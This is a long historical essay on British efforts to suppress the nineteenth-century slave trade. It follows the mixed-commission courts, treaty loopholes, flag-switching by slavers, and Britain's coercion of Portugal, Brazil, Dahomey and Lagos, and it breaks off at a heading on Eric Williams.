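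One family at Havana sent a woman to work as a slave on a sugar plantation, although the court had freed her. When her young daughter was about to be sold, she hid the girl with friends, who took the child to the British consulate. The authorities jailed the mother and the friends for refusing to say where the girl was. David Turnbull, the British consul, reported the case in December 1841 and eventually obtained certificates of freedom for mother and daughter. The mother should already have had one. Few *emancipados* had a consul to argue for them.

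Britain's remedy was to ship *emancipados* to its own colonies, mostly Jamaica. Foreigners who had always suspected that British planters were behind the campaign could now point out that Britain was taking labourers from Cuba and giving them to those planters. The history website Brewminate, whose wider count includes people freed by British and other national courts, reports that of 177,000 people taken off captured slave ships, most lived as farmers or fishermen, about a quarter went to the British West Indies as contract labourers, and a few thousand lived as slaves in all but name. The last number looks low, because the Havana and Rio courts alone freed about 13,000 people, and Britain resettled only some of them.

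### The *Maria da Gloria* and the equator

The courts could condemn only the ships that the treaties covered, and Portugal's treaty let British officers seize slavers only north of the equator. In 1826 the court at Freetown had to restore two Brazilian ships, the *Activo* and the *Perpetuo Defensor*, under the rules that Brazil had inherited from Portugal. Their crews had bought captives illegally north of the equator, but the navy had caught the ships south of it. While the ships lay in quarantine, before lawyers had settled what the owners were due, the captives revolted, took the boats and escaped to the mainland. The British government authorised the colony to treat them as free.

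The British navy captured the *Maria da Gloria* in the South Atlantic with 432 captives aboard and took it to the Anglo-Brazilian court at Rio. The ship had a Portuguese flag and papers, so the court decided that it had no jurisdiction. Lieutenant Joseph Denman then had to sail the ship back across the Atlantic to the Anglo-Portuguese court at Freetown, and 78 people died on the way. In March 1834 that court ruled that the ship was Portuguese, but that the navy had no right to seize it south of the equator. The court returned the ship to its owner, and the surviving captives crossed the ocean for a third time. In all, 208 people died after the Rio court turned the ship away.

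The Portuguese seats at Freetown were vacant, so two British commissioners made this 1834 decision on their own. They followed the treaty and did not condemn the ship, although they hated the result. "As men, our feelings have been greatly distressed," they wrote to Palmerston. British judges sitting alone therefore did not always find a reason to condemn.

Palmerston thought the court at Rio had made the mistake. In October 1834 he told the commissioners there that a merchant's nationality depended on where he lived and did business, not where he was born. By that rule, the court should have treated the *Maria da Gloria* as Brazilian and condemned it, because its owner lived in Rio. He told them to apply the rule from then on. Judges also stopped putting captives back on ships they returned to their owners. Portugal kept its exemption south of the equator until 1842.

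### Ships with no captives aboard

Under the original treaties, an officer had to release a slaver bound for Africa if it had no captives aboard, even if he found shackles in the hold and planks ready for a slave deck. He could only hope to catch it again once it was full. Dealers on the African coast could also put their captives back ashore when a warship appeared. In 1822 and 1823 Spain, the Netherlands and Portugal each agreed that a ship could be condemned on clear proof that it had carried captives earlier on the same voyage, and the smell was often proof enough.

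The Dutch also accepted an equipment clause, a treaty term that let officers seize a ship fitted out for slaving even if it had never carried a captive. But few slavers used the Dutch flag by then. According to *The treaty of 1835* (2009), the Spanish government asked in 1826 what else it could do against the trade, and Canning proposed that it copy the Dutch clause. Spain was still refusing in 1830, but it agreed in principle in September 1834 and signed the treaty on 28 June 1835.

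The new clause let an officer detain a ship if it had even one item from a list that included open gratings over the hatches, extra bulkheads, spare planks, shackles, and more water, food, mats or cooking pots than the crew could need. Milne used it in April 1840, when he chased the Spanish schooner *Mercedita* for 38 miles near the Cayman Islands, three days after it had left Cuba for Africa. He found no captives, but he found oversized boilers and large water casks, and the Havana court condemned the ship. In all, the mixed commissions condemned at least 225 ships with no captives aboard, about two in every five condemnations.

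### From the Spanish flag to the Portuguese

The *Mercedita* was unusual in still flying the Spanish flag in 1840. The historian David Murray counted the slave ships arriving in Cuba each year by flag, and Beeler reprints his figures.

| Flag | 1834 | 1835 | 1836 | 1837 | 1838 | 1839 | 1840 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 29 | 42 | 29 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Portuguese | 3 | 8 | 14 | 48 | 44 | 29 | 29 |
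| Other | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| All ships | 33 | 50 | 43 | 51 | 50 | 37 | 41 |

Between 1835 and 1837 the number of Spanish ships fell by 39 and the number of Portuguese ships rose by 40, while the total rose by one. This is a very clear case of displacement. Portugal had refused an equipment clause, so a merchant who changed his flag could again sail to Africa with little risk until he had loaded captives. The delay in 1836 also fits, since Spanish officials in Havana had still not heard of the treaty that January.

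The navy's captures rose and then fell at about the same time. British warships seized 25 slavers in 1835, 54 in 1836 and 31 in 1837, according to Beeler's count of ships brought before the mixed commissions. For about a year the clause seems to have caught merchants who had not yet changed flags. Captain Henry Matson, who was on the African coast at the time, told Parliament that the trade there had fallen a great deal after the Spanish treaty, but the arrivals in Cuba do not support his claim.

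Martinez is more cautious about the cause. She notes that the whole trade was growing in these years, so the Portuguese flag might have become more common anyway. That may explain part of its growth on the Brazilian route, but it cannot explain the Cuban figures, because the total there hardly changed while the mix of flags did. The Portuguese share had also begun to rise in 1834 and 1835, before officers could use the clause. Merchants may have been anticipating it, but the number of Spanish ships was rising too, so merchants were not yet abandoning the Spanish flag.

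Real Portuguese merchants may also have taken over business from Spanish ones, but the cases at Freetown count against this as the main explanation. In 1838 the court there condemned the *Diligente*, the *Sirse* and the *Opposição* as Spanish ships under Portuguese colours, because their owners lived in Spanish territory or their voyages began and ended there. It did the same with six more in 1841. British judges were eager to reach that result, but there was independent evidence that false papers were easy to get. The Portuguese consul at Havana was issuing them to slavers, and Lisbon withdrew his authority when Britain complained. When Milne visited Havana early in 1838, every slaver he saw was flying Portuguese colours. He told his brother that the traders chose "the Flag which gives most protection".

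The day after taking the *Arrogante*, Milne stopped the Portuguese-flagged *Maria Therese*, which had just landed its captives, and let it go. He later did the same with another such ship, the *Constitution*. Beeler thinks that the 1823 articles might have justified seizing the *Maria Therese*, but they seem to have been written for slavers who unloaded in Africa to avoid capture. By the time a prize crew had taken either ship to Freetown, the smell left by the captives might have gone. One voyage by the frigate *Vênus*, recorded in the SlaveVoyages database, involved most of the gaps in the treaties. The ship was built in Baltimore in 1838, left Havana under the Portuguese flag, bought captives in Mozambique and delivered them without being captured.

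Many slavers carried two flags and two sets of papers and showed whichever suited the warship in sight. The Anglo-Spanish treaty of 1817, printed in *Treaty concerning the slave trade*, already banned British subjects from slave trading "by any Vessel or under any Flag whatsoever". Palmerston's rule about residence extended the same idea to foreign owners, and the Freetown court applied it even to ships with American papers. In 1839 British officers brought the *Eagle* and the *Clara* to New York under American flags. The American attorney general concluded that the ships were Spanish and the government declined to try them, so the British navy took them to Freetown, where the court condemned them. The rule worked only if a court could find out who the owner was and where he lived, and a merchant could still conceal his ownership by hiring a Portuguese resident of Portugal or its colonies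 to pose as the owner.

### The clause Brazil had not ratified

Brazil's government had negotiated an equipment clause, but its legislature did not ratify it. In 1839 the British judges in the Anglo-Brazilian courts began condemning empty Brazilian ships anyway, starting with cases such as the *Emprehendedor* at Freetown and the *Maria Carlota* at Rio. They held that the existing treaties covered ships fitted out for slaving. The best argument for this reading is that the 1826 treaty had made all Brazilian slave trading piracy, and a ship sailing to Africa with a slave deck and irons was surely taking part in it.

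The Brazilian commissioners objected, on instructions from their government. The treaty's rules for search and seizure came from the Anglo-Portuguese convention of 1817, which allowed officers to detain ships with captives aboard. In 1823 Portugal had extended the rules only to ships that had carried captives earlier in the voyage. Britain had asked the Dutch, the Spanish and Brazil itself for an express clause on equipment, which would have been pointless if the old wording already covered it. Brazil's legislature had declined to ratify the amendment containing that clause, so Brazil had not agreed to it. Making the trade a crime also did not settle who could seize the ships. Martinez thinks the Brazilian judges probably had the better legal argument, and that seems right.

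Brito (2023), in *Seeking Capture, Resisting Seizure*, complains that many histories of suppression take the British position for granted and leave readers unsure how Britain's treaty partners responded. She stresses that diplomats gave the navy its freedom to act by turning naval power into legal rights against other states. On that view the wording of the treaties mattered a great deal, because a British officer could lawfully stop a Brazilian ship in peacetime only if Brazil had granted that right.

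Another dispute that year supports the idea that Brazil's objection was more than obstruction. Its judge at Rio wanted to let owners lodge an embargo, a kind of appeal under Brazilian law, against the court's decisions. The British judge replied that the treaty ruled out appeals, and the Brazilian government considered the point and conceded it in April 1839. Brazil's position thus followed the treaty's text in both disputes. The British judges, who had relied on the exact words to refuse appeals, went well beyond them a few months later to condemn empty ships.

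The British judges at Freetown could adopt the new reading unopposed because no Brazilian judge took part in a decision there between February 1837 and January 1842. At Rio, where a Brazilian judge was present, the result usually depended on which arbitrator was chosen by lot. A Brazilian judge occasionally agreed to condemn a ship, but more often a ship lost its case because the British arbitrator had been chosen. This soon became settled practice, and the courts condemned a large number of Brazilian ships for their equipment alone.

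The new reading closed the gap faster than negotiation would have, and it must have kept many people off the ships. Governments could also no longer rely on the limits in their treaties with Britain. In August 1839, for example, Parliament authorised British courts to condemn Portuguese slave ships without Portugal's agreement. Brazil's treaty provisions for searches and mixed commissions ran out in March 1845, and Brazil refused to renew them.

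## Compelling the states that still refused

When Spain accepted the equipment clause in 1835, slave traders moved to the Portuguese flag. Lord Palmerston, foreign secretary for most of the 1830s, wanted Portugal to accept the same clause and give up its exemption south of the equator. He negotiated for five years before he used force.

### Portugal and the Act of 1839

Between 1834 and 1839 Palmerston's envoy in Lisbon, Lord Howard de Walden, held three rounds of talks with four Portuguese governments. McGregor (2019), in *Lord Palmerston and British Anti-Slavery, 1830-1865*, follows the talks through Palmerston's papers and finds him more patient than his reputation suggests. In April 1836 the two sides had a treaty ready to sign, but the Portuguese minister left office a day later. A revolution that September brought in Sá da Bandeira, who negotiated until 1839 without signing. The Portuguese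 objected, among other things, that the treaty had no end date. Sá da Bandeira also threatened to expel every Englishman and confiscate their property if the navy seized a Portuguese ship south of the equator. By December 1838 Palmerston's own threats had had no effect in Lisbon, and he began to prepare a bill.

Palmerston argued, with good reason, that Portugal had been breaking the 1817 treaty for years, because Brazil's independence had left Portuguese slavers no lawful market across the Atlantic. He also claimed, less convincingly, that when one state flagrantly broke a treaty, the wronged state could enforce it without further consent. The closest thing in existing law was reprisal, in which a wronged state seized the property of the offender's subjects until it got satisfaction. Under Palmerston's scheme, however, British judges would confiscate Portuguese ships permanently. Baron Sabroza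 replied for Portugal that a foreign legislature could not supply the consent that a sovereign had withheld.

The House of Lords rejected the first bill on 1 August 1839. The Duke of Wellington objected that only the Crown could take steps that might lead to war, and that ministers should not ask Parliament to share the decision. So on 15 August Palmerston ordered the navy to seize slavers under the Portuguese flag anywhere on the high seas, with or without captives aboard, and to take them to British courts. An hour later Lord Melbourne, the prime minister, moved a new bill to protect naval officers from lawsuits, and Parliament passed it that month.

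Portugal called the Act a flagrant violation of international law, stationed a frigate off Belém, near Lisbon, and hinted that it would break off relations. Palmerston sent three more ships of the line to the Tagus, but he ruled out blockading Portugal or using the squadron there to extract a signature. If war came, he meant to fight it in Portugal's colonies, several of which, he wrote, "would suit us remarkably well". Some foreign governments suspected Britain of commercial motives, and this remark would have supported their suspicion.

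Portugal then appealed to the governments that had taken part in the Vienna settlement of 1815. Belgium and France offered to mediate, but Palmerston refused, and no government did more. The other signatories of the declaration had at least agreed that the trade must end, and Portugal was asking them to help protect ships that were carrying it on. Portugal was also not important enough for any of them to quarrel with Britain over it.

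For almost three years the navy seized Portuguese slavers, and courts condemned them either under the new Act or as disguised Spanish and Brazilian ships. In 1842 Portugal signed a treaty that closed the old loopholes, created more mixed commissions, and let the commissions hold slavers' crews until Portugal could try them. Parliament repealed the Portuguese part of the 1839 Act that August. Martinez finds that Portugal then began to prosecute some crews seriously and sent more of its own warships after slavers off Africa. Witnesses told Parliament in 1848 that Portugal had been making serious efforts for several years, but disagreed about how well these worked.

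The Act had removed the advantage of refusing, because the navy was already seizing Portuguese slave ships everywhere. Portugal had little more to lose by agreeing to the seizures, and signing put Portuguese judges back on the courts that decided the cases.

### How the Brazilian treaty ran out

In October 1830 Brazil's envoy in London asked Britain to close the mixed commissions, arguing that their only purpose had been to separate lawful slaving from unlawful, and that all Brazilian slaving was now unlawful. Palmerston replied the following year that the treaty kept the commissions running for fifteen years after the ban, until 13 March 1845. Brito recounts that on 12 March 1845 Brazil notified Britain that the right of search would end the next day, along with the rest of the rules on capture and trial.

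The Council of State, which advised the emperor, recommended that Brazil wait for a British proposal and hold out for the arrangement France had obtained, under which each country's courts tried its own ships. Councillor Lopes Gama thought this was dangerous. Once the rules on searching had expired, only the first article of the 1826 treaty remained, in which Brazil had agreed that slave trading by its subjects would be treated as piracy. He warned that Britain could use that article with no rules left to restrain it.

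In May 1845 the government's law officers conceded that the search rules had lapsed but advised that the piracy article still let Britain seize Brazilian slavers on the high seas and punish them as pirates. In August Parliament passed the Aberdeen Act, named after Lord Aberdeen, who had succeeded Palmerston as foreign secretary in 1841. The act empowered British courts to condemn Brazilian slave ships without Brazil's participation.

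Brazil protested that it had promised only to make slave trading a crime under its own law and to punish it in its own courts. Britain, it said, could complain if Brazil failed to do so but could not take over the punishment. Brazil argued that if the word "piracy" had given British officers the right to search and seize ships, the rest of the 1826 treaty, which granted those rights in detail, would have been unnecessary. It also repeated Sir William Scott's distinction between pirates and slave traders. Aberdeen replied that the article did not reserve punishment to Brazil, and that anyone whom a treaty called a pirate was by definition subject to other countries' laws.

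Brazil had the stronger argument. Britain's own law officers had advised in 1835 that, under the treaty, a court in Rio should try slave traders for piracy under Brazilian law. The case of the *Felicidade* also supported Brazil's position. A British ship captured this Brazilian schooner in 1845 because it was equipped for slaving, and the prisoners then killed the British sailors aboard and retook it. An English court sentenced them to death, but the appeal judges overturned the convictions because the capture had been unlawful. Robert Phillimore, a leading British writer on international law, explained that the slave trade was not piracy under the law of nations, so British courts had no jurisdiction over what happened on the ship.

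Britain's real grievance was that Brazil was not keeping its promise. A Brazilian law of November 1831 freed captives brought into the country and made importers and knowing buyers liable for the cost of returning them to Africa, but the trade resumed within a few years.

### British warships in Brazilian harbours

The Aberdeen Act filled the British courts with cases but did not reduce the trade. The vice-admiralty court on St Helena heard thirty-three cases in the first half of 1848, nineteen of them involving Brazilian ships. Bethell counts 350 captures between 1846 and 1850. British officials still estimated that more than 50,000 captives a year were reaching Brazil in the late 1840s, far more than at the start of the decade, partly because Britain had cut its duties on Brazilian sugar, which raised demand for labour.

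In August 1848 Palmerston, back at the Foreign Office, asked James Hudson, the British envoy in Rio, for vigorous ideas. Hudson suggested occupying several Brazilian islands and coastal towns, blockading Rio and Bahia until they ran short of food, and encouraging a slave revolt in Bahia. Palmerston chose instead to send warships after slavers inside Brazilian waters, which a few officers had already begun to do on their own initiative. He overruled the admiral on the station, who had reprimanded his officers for giving Brazil cause for offence. In April 1850 Palmerston told the Admiralty that the Act set no geographical limit, so officers could seize slavers in Brazilian waters as well as on the high seas. The navy received a standing order to this effect on 22 June. The Act did not expressly allow seizures in Brazilian waters, and most later historians have thought Palmerston's reading wrong.

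Fighting broke out within weeks. At the beginning of July HMS *Cormorant* went into the river at Paranaguá, in southern Brazil, and towed out three slavers. Slave traders who had taken over the harbour fort fired on the ship as it left, killing one British sailor and wounding two. Once out of range, Commander Schomberg decided that two of the slavers could not survive the voyage to St Helena and burned them in view of the people on shore. In Rio crowds stoned British sailors and broke into boarding houses where British people lodged. Rumours spread that the navy was about to bombard the city and carry off the crown jewels. Palmerston demanded an apology. The foreign minister, Paulino José Soares de Sousa, refused, arguing that the *Cormorant* had no right to be there, but he dismissed the fort's commandant for leaving his post.

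On 4 September 1850 Brazil passed a new law against the slave trade, and this time the government enforced it on land, where captives came ashore and buyers met them. According to Martinez, traders landed more than 30,000 captives in 1850, 5,000 in 1851 and none in 1853. In 1855 the *Mary E. Smith*, a schooner fitted out in Boston, arrived with 400 captives and could not find anywhere to land them. Food and water were running out by the time a Brazilian warship captured it.

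### What made Brazil act

On 3 September 1850 Palmerston told Sir Francis Baring, the First Lord of the Admiralty, that the navy had achieved in a few weeks what years of diplomatic notes had not. The law is dated the next day, so he must have been judging by reports of the July clashes.

Bethell's history of the Brazilian trade also gives the most weight to British force. Jeffrey Needell stresses the statesmanship of the ministers in Rio and a political balance that allowed them to take on the slave traders. Other historians emphasise the fear of slave revolt. They disagree more about how much each cause mattered than about the facts. Bethell too describes Brazilian opinion turning against the trade in the years before 1850, and Needell does not deny that the British navy was in the harbours.

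The order of events is the best evidence for Bethell. A bill against the trade had sat unfinished in the Brazilian parliament since 1848, and the deputies took it up again and passed it about two weeks after the fight at Paranaguá. In July Paulino had asked the Council of State whether Brazil should resist the navy or suppress the trade itself, so the government had probably not yet made up its mind. Eusébio de Queirós, the minister of justice, told the deputies in 1852 that the cabinet had intended to act before the British attacks. He may have been telling the truth, but he had reason not to admit that foreign warships had dictated a Brazilian law, just as Palmerston had reason to credit his own policy.

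Events after September 1850 are better evidence for Needell. The 1831 law had also followed British pressure, but officials had let it lapse. The 1850 law was enforced, which required work the Royal Navy could not do, such as policing beaches and prosecuting importers who had friends in government. A cabinet without a secure majority might have passed the law to get the warships out of the harbours and then done nothing, as its predecessors had. The comparison is imperfect because the British threat continued. In November 1850 Palmerston was still promising "signal retributive calamity" for any town that attacked a British ship, and the Aberdeen Act stayed in force until 1869.

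Fear of revolt does not easily explain the timing of the law. Hudson himself reported that enslaved Africans in Bahia had already tried to free themselves, and the largest rising there was in 1835, yet landings were higher in the late 1840s than before that rising. Fear probably made it easier for ministers to defend the law to slaveholders, but they could have cited it at any time in the previous fifteen years.

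Most plausibly, British warships forced Brazil to decide in 1850, and the strength of its cabinet determined whether the decision would last. If so, British force would have achieved much less in 1840, when Brazil's governments were weaker. Nobody can test that directly, though the failure of the 1831 law supports it.

### Algiers and the African coast

Britain had used much greater force against Algiers thirty-four years earlier, over a different kind of slavery. The North African state's corsairs had long captured European sailors and villagers and held them for ransom or labour. In the spring of 1816 Algerian troops killed a large party of Mediterranean fishermen working under British protection. On 27 August a British fleet under Lord Exmouth, joined by a Dutch squadron, bombarded the city for most of a day. The dey, who ruled Algiers, released more than a thousand captives and promised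 to stop enslaving Christians. The promise did not cover the Africans whom Algerians bought from across the Sahara.

Only the month before, the British government had admitted that it could not lawfully stop a French slave ship in peacetime. Contemporaries noticed the contrast, which British anger over the fishermen partly explains. But Castlereagh, who had told the Commons that morals were never well taught by the sword, was evidently prepared to use force against a Muslim state for the sake of European captives.

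In West Africa, Britain used force and treaties together from the start. In 1840 Captain Joseph Denman, who as a lieutenant had sailed the *Maria da Gloria* back to Freetown, went ashore at Gallinas, south of Sierra Leone, to rescue a woman held there. He also persuaded the local ruler to sign a treaty banning the slave trade, and the ruler's men helped him burn the Spanish dealers' storehouses. Slaving in the area fell sharply, and traders as far away as Cuba were alarmed. Parliament rewarded Denman and his men with £4,000.

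Aberdeen then circulated legal advice that such raids broke international law, and the trade picked up again. One of the Spanish dealers sued Denman in a British court for £180,000, and Denman did not win the case until 1848. The Queen's Advocate, the government's adviser on international law, then advised that officers could destroy slave depots on shore if a treaty with the local ruler allowed it. This gave naval captains a strong reason to make treaties. A Commons committee listed forty such agreements in 1848, and British and French officers eventually made more than 150.

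Palmerston took care over what to call Britain's agreements with African rulers. In 1839 James Bandinel, who ran the Foreign Office's slave trade department, drafted a model treaty similar to those Britain offered European states. It asked African rulers to stop and search suspected ships in their waters, and it let them judge slavers caught under their own flags. Palmerston had him reduce it to a short agreement, saying that "barbarous and semi-barbarous tribes" might not understand a formal treaty. In Bandinel's second version, only British ships could search and only British courts could judge. In December 1840 Palmerston asked for the word "treaty" to be dropped, officially because it implied a negotiation under the Foreign Office. James Stephen, the senior official at the Colonial Office, wrote in 1841 that the purpose was to distinguish agreements with "barbarous Chiefs" from the compacts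 of civilised states. Bandinel cut the text to a single page and replaced "negotiate" with "confer" in the officers' instructions.

### Dahomey and Lagos

Most coastal rulers signed quickly, McGregor writes, often after bribes, threats or both. King Gezo of Dahomey and King Kosoko of Lagos did not.

Neither the British drafts nor Palmerston's letters allowed for the possibility that African governments had slave trade policies of their own, although some had limited the export of captives long before Britain did. The kingdom of Benin stopped selling male captives to Europeans in the sixteenth century and kept the restriction for well over a hundred years. In the 1780s the Muslim rulers of Futa Toro, on the Senegal River, forbade traders to march captives through their territory for sale. Benin still kept slaves, and Futa Toro's rulers were mainly concerned to protect Muslims, but Britain's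 1807 Act was also limited, since it left slavery in the colonies untouched.

Gezo argued much as Spain had in its correspondence of 1814. He accepted that other kinds of trade could be profitable and did not defend slaving in principle, but he said his subjects would not tolerate a sudden change. In 1850 he asked Britain to stop the trade in the smaller states first and to leave his port of Ouidah open meanwhile. He had signed a treaty in 1843 in return for yearly compensation, but Aberdeen refused to ratify it because he thought the sum too large. Britain had given Spain £400,000 and nearly three years to end its trade, and in 1826 it had given Brazil three years.

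In September 1851 Palmerston ordered a blockade of the whole Dahomean coast. It began in January 1852 and also stopped the trade of neighbouring states, some of which had never dealt with Britain. Gezo signed a short agreement within two weeks but refused the standard one, which would have required him to give up human sacrifice, expel foreign slave dealers, protect missionaries and leave the neighbouring town of Abeokuta in peace. The navy kept up the blockade until June, when a new government in London lifted it although Gezo had not accepted the remaining terms. The Foreign Office ordered another blockade in 1864.

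At Lagos, Britain planned to replace the king, Kosoko. He had driven out his predecessor, Akitoye, who now promised to end the slave trade if Britain restored him. Missionaries at Abeokuta supported Akitoye, and Palmerston argued that he was the rightful ruler because the people had accepted him and the king of Benin had crowned him. Baring objected that Britain had no cause for war because Kosoko had never made a treaty, so he had not broken one. He added that Britain had never treated a European slave trader as a pirate without a treaty that allowed it. Palmerston replied that a civilised nation had a perfect right to tell a "barbarian chief" to stop slaving, and to shoot him like a mad dog if he did not. He wrote to Lord John Russell, the prime minister, that anyone who did not care about the slave trade was free to "discuss Vattel with Kosoko". Emer de Vattel's treatise, the standard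 authority on the law of nations, condemned interference in another state's government. Russell answered that he was ready to overlook a violation of Vattel's rules where a slave-trading chief was concerned.

John Beecroft, the British consul on the coast, attacked Lagos without waiting for the order. In February 1851 Palmerston had told him to remind Kosoko that British warships could easily reach the town, and Beecroft took this as permission. When Kosoko rejected the treaty in November, Beecroft sent in HMS *Bloodhound*, which ran aground under fire from the town. The commodore covered up the failure by reporting that Kosoko's men had shot at a flag of truce. In late December a larger force shelled Lagos for three days and burned nearly half of it. Fifteen of the attackers died and about seventy-five were badly wounded. Nobody seems to have counted the African dead. Kosoko escaped, and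 Akitoye signed the treaty on 1 January 1852. Earl Granville, who had just replaced Palmerston, told Beecroft that neither the circumstances nor his instructions justified what he had done, but Britain let the treaty stand.

### The word "civilised"

Keene (2007), in *A Case Study of the Construction of International Hierarchy*, compares Britain's treaties with European powers, American republics, Muslim rulers and West African chiefs to explain why their terms differ so much. He accepts that the partner's strength had some influence, but argues that the decisive factor was a legal doctrine that had emerged in the late eighteenth century. The doctrine treated treaties as a principal source of international law and separated a "family of civilized nations" from "barbarous peoples". On this view, civilised states made the law by agreeing among themselves, so rulers outside the family had no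 part in making it and could not claim its protection. The Vienna declaration had appealed to the public voice of civilised countries to shame the states that were still trading in slaves, whereas Britain used the same word in its African policy to distinguish the rulers it did not have to consult.

McGregor describes Palmerston's practice in detail and finds that Palmerston ranked states in three grades, with the great powers and the United States above states he considered merely civilised.

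| Partner | How Britain proposed terms | Who patrolled | Who judged captured ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| European great powers | Full negotiation | Both sides | Each state's own courts |
| Smaller European states | Usually an invitation to join the Anglo-French conventions | Mutual right, but several sent no ships | Usually their own courts |
| Spanish American republics | A standard draft copied from the 1835 Spanish treaty | Mutual right, but several were exempt from African patrols | Mixed courts, except for Mexico, Venezuela and New Granada |
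| West African rulers | A one-page British agreement | Britain | British courts |

Palmerston's invitations to the smaller European states were form letters with blanks for the names of the country and its ruler. Even the order of signatures followed rank. Britain and France each signed first in their own copies of the treaty with Hamburg, Bremen and Lübeck, but the cities did not sign first in their own. When a clerk put Britain first in the wrong copies, the French ambassador refused to sign until someone corrected them.

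A simpler explanation than Keene's is that Britain coerced those who could not retaliate. This explanation has much in its favour. Palmerston himself wrote to Baring in July 1851 that "limited power and not limited right" had generally made Britain use persuasion rather than summary force outside Africa.

Palmerston was more accommodating towards stronger states. In October 1840 Commander Henry Matson searched the *Tigris*, a genuinely American slaver, and sent it to Salem for trial. Palmerston told Washington that he had censured Matson, and ordered the navy to leave American ships alone even if they were slaving. The year before, when Russia demanded the return of the *Goloubtchik*, a suspected Spanish slaver under Russian colours, he gave it up without argument. The First Lord of the Admiralty was sure the ship was Spanish, and reported that its captain meant to sail straight back to Africa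 for captives.

France got rougher treatment when it was vulnerable. In 1831 the new government of Louis-Philippe badly needed allies, and British officers were stopping French merchant ships with no right to do it. Talleyrand, then ambassador in London, protested, and Palmerston ignored him. The Duke de Broglie later recalled that France could either challenge the searches or sign a treaty to regulate them, and was in no position to challenge them.

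Cuba is an even better test because Spain was weak and Cuba's slave trade was large. In the 1850s Spain could not have stopped the Royal Navy from entering Cuban harbours, as the navy had done in Brazil. Martinez explains that Britain held back because relations with the United States were tense and it did not want to give the Americans an excuse to annex the island. Keene's doctrine cannot explain why Britain treated Spain and Brazil differently, since both counted as civilised, but the presence of a strong neighbour that wanted Cuba does explain it.

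A state's weakness does not fully explain how Britain treated it. Mexico, Venezuela and New Granada were far weaker than Britain, yet they refused mixed courts on the ground that only their own judges could try their citizens, and Palmerston gave way. Their slave trades were tiny, so he gave up little. He also treated Brazil and Lagos very differently within little more than a year, though both carried on slaving that Britain wanted to stop and neither could have defeated the British navy. In Brazil he insisted on a legal basis, however thin, in a treaty and an Act of Parliament, and rejected Hudson's plans to seize territory or provoke a revolt. In Lagos he planned to overthrow the king and told the prime minister not to worry about the law. Brazil was much larger and a valuable customer, which explains some of his restraint but hardly the difference in his legal arguments.

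The strongest evidence for Keene's view is the removal of the word "treaty". This gave Britain no ships or rights on the African coast beyond those in Bandinel's second draft. It changed only the status of the other party, and Stephen wrote in his note that this was the purpose. Strength therefore seems to explain which states Britain forced and when it stopped, while the doctrine explains why it felt obliged to justify itself in Lisbon and Rio but not in Lagos.

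States ranked as only partly civilised understood how much depended on being called civilised. Palmerston wrote in 1850 that "half-civilised" governments such as Portugal and Brazil needed "a dressing down every eight or ten years". In September 1849 Brazil's foreign minister, Viscount Olinda, had claimed a place for Brazil among the civilised nations by accusing Britain of violating "those principles by which civilised nations now regulate their international relations".

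### Consent under threat

Writers on the law of nations in this period generally accepted that a treaty bound a state even if it had signed under force, since peace treaties would otherwise have been useless to the winner. Threats against the person who signed, however, could make a treaty void. By this standard Portugal's treaty of 1842 was valid, whatever the merits of the Act that produced it, because British officers had threatened Portuguese shipping and not Portuguese ministers.

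A fairer test of legitimacy is what the coerced government had already agreed to. Portugal had accepted limits on its trade in return for money, and its ships were breaking them. Britain was largely enforcing that agreement, though its demand for an equipment clause went further. Brazil had promised to end its trade altogether and was plainly failing to, but it had not given Britain the power to enter its harbours. Kosoko had promised nothing, so Britain's legal case was weakest against Lagos, where it used the most violence and had the least to fear from other powers.

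The captives had not consented to any of this either. *Possibilities and Limits of International Cooperation* (2021), a chapter in a history of humanitarian intervention, argues that the campaign gave rise to a new idea of intervention, in which states enforced a humanitarian norm by arms if necessary. A few people at the time did argue in those terms. In July 1839 John Murray, a former secretary of the Glasgow abolition society, urged Palmerston to invoke an old principle that a strong nation could protect a weak one from its oppressors, and to apply it to Africa against every slave-trading state. Palmerston did not use the argument. It would have applied to the United States as much as to Portugal, and it would have treated Africans as a people with rights under the law of nations, a status he was about to remove from their treaties. Yet it was the only available argument that centred on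 the captives, whom the treaty arguments treated as evidence of a broken promise between governments.

The agreement Britain had imposed on Lagos could not last without British support. Akitoye died in 1853, and many believed that chiefs loyal to Kosoko had poisoned him. Kosoko's followers kept raiding from the lagoon, and slave dealers began to return. In 1861 Palmerston's government, with Russell now at the Foreign Office, decided to annex the town. Akitoye's son Dosunmu refused to cede it. The next day a British consul and a naval commander threatened to fire rockets into his house, and on 6 August he signed the treaty of cession aboard HMS *Prometheus*. Two days later he wrote to Queen Victoria describing the threat, and the following June Baring quoted the letter to the House of Commons.

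## What the campaign cost Britain and why it kept paying

Kaufmann and Pape point out that Lagos, annexed in 1861, was the first territory with much commercial promise that Britain gained through the campaign. For half a century, critics in Paris, Washington, Madrid and Lisbon had suspected that Britain wanted to control other countries' shipping or ruin rival sugar colonies. French newspapers were full of such accusations from 1840 to 1845, and in 1845 several warned that in a war Britain would stir up slave revolts in the French islands.

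### Control of the seas and rival sugar

Britain acquired several naval stations in West Africa, but they were of little use except against slavers. Even ships sailing to India swung far out towards Brazil before turning back to the southern tip of Africa. The stations became more useful in the 1880s, for loading coal and reaching the interior, but nobody could have planned for that in 1807. Britain also returned French slave ships with apologies, and in 1841 ordered its officers to leave American ones alone, which a government trying to control foreign shipping would hardly have done.

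Castlereagh's rejection of the Tsar's neutral fleet in 1818 is the best evidence for the suspicion that Britain used the campaign against the slave trade to gain command of the sea. But it supports only the weaker charge that Britain would not give up that command to end the trade.

The campaign probably made Britain less secure. The quarrel over ship searches helped keep Britain and France apart after 1841, although they had already fallen out over Egypt in 1840. Kaufmann and Pape argue that Britain sought an understanding with Russia because of this estrangement, and that this encouraged the Tsar to take the risks that led to the Crimean War. Their claim about the Tsar is speculative.

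The theory that Britain was protecting its sugar planters is harder to dismiss. Kaufmann and Pape reject it, arguing that by the late 1830s, when Britain began to press hard, a smaller foreign slave trade would have raised sugar prices for British consumers. Only the West Indian planters would have gained, and they had little political influence left, with 12 to 19 reliable votes in the Commons in 1833. But Britain had been pressing Spain and Portugal since 1814. In the mid-1820s the planters and their allies still had 35 to 56 members of the Commons, so a minister in Madrid had some reason to think they were influential.

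Parliament's 1846 vote to equalise the duties on foreign and British colonial sugar is better evidence against the theory, because it let Cuban and Brazilian planters compete on equal terms in the British market. A government trying to ruin those planters would have kept the higher duties on their sugar.

### Eric Williams and his critics

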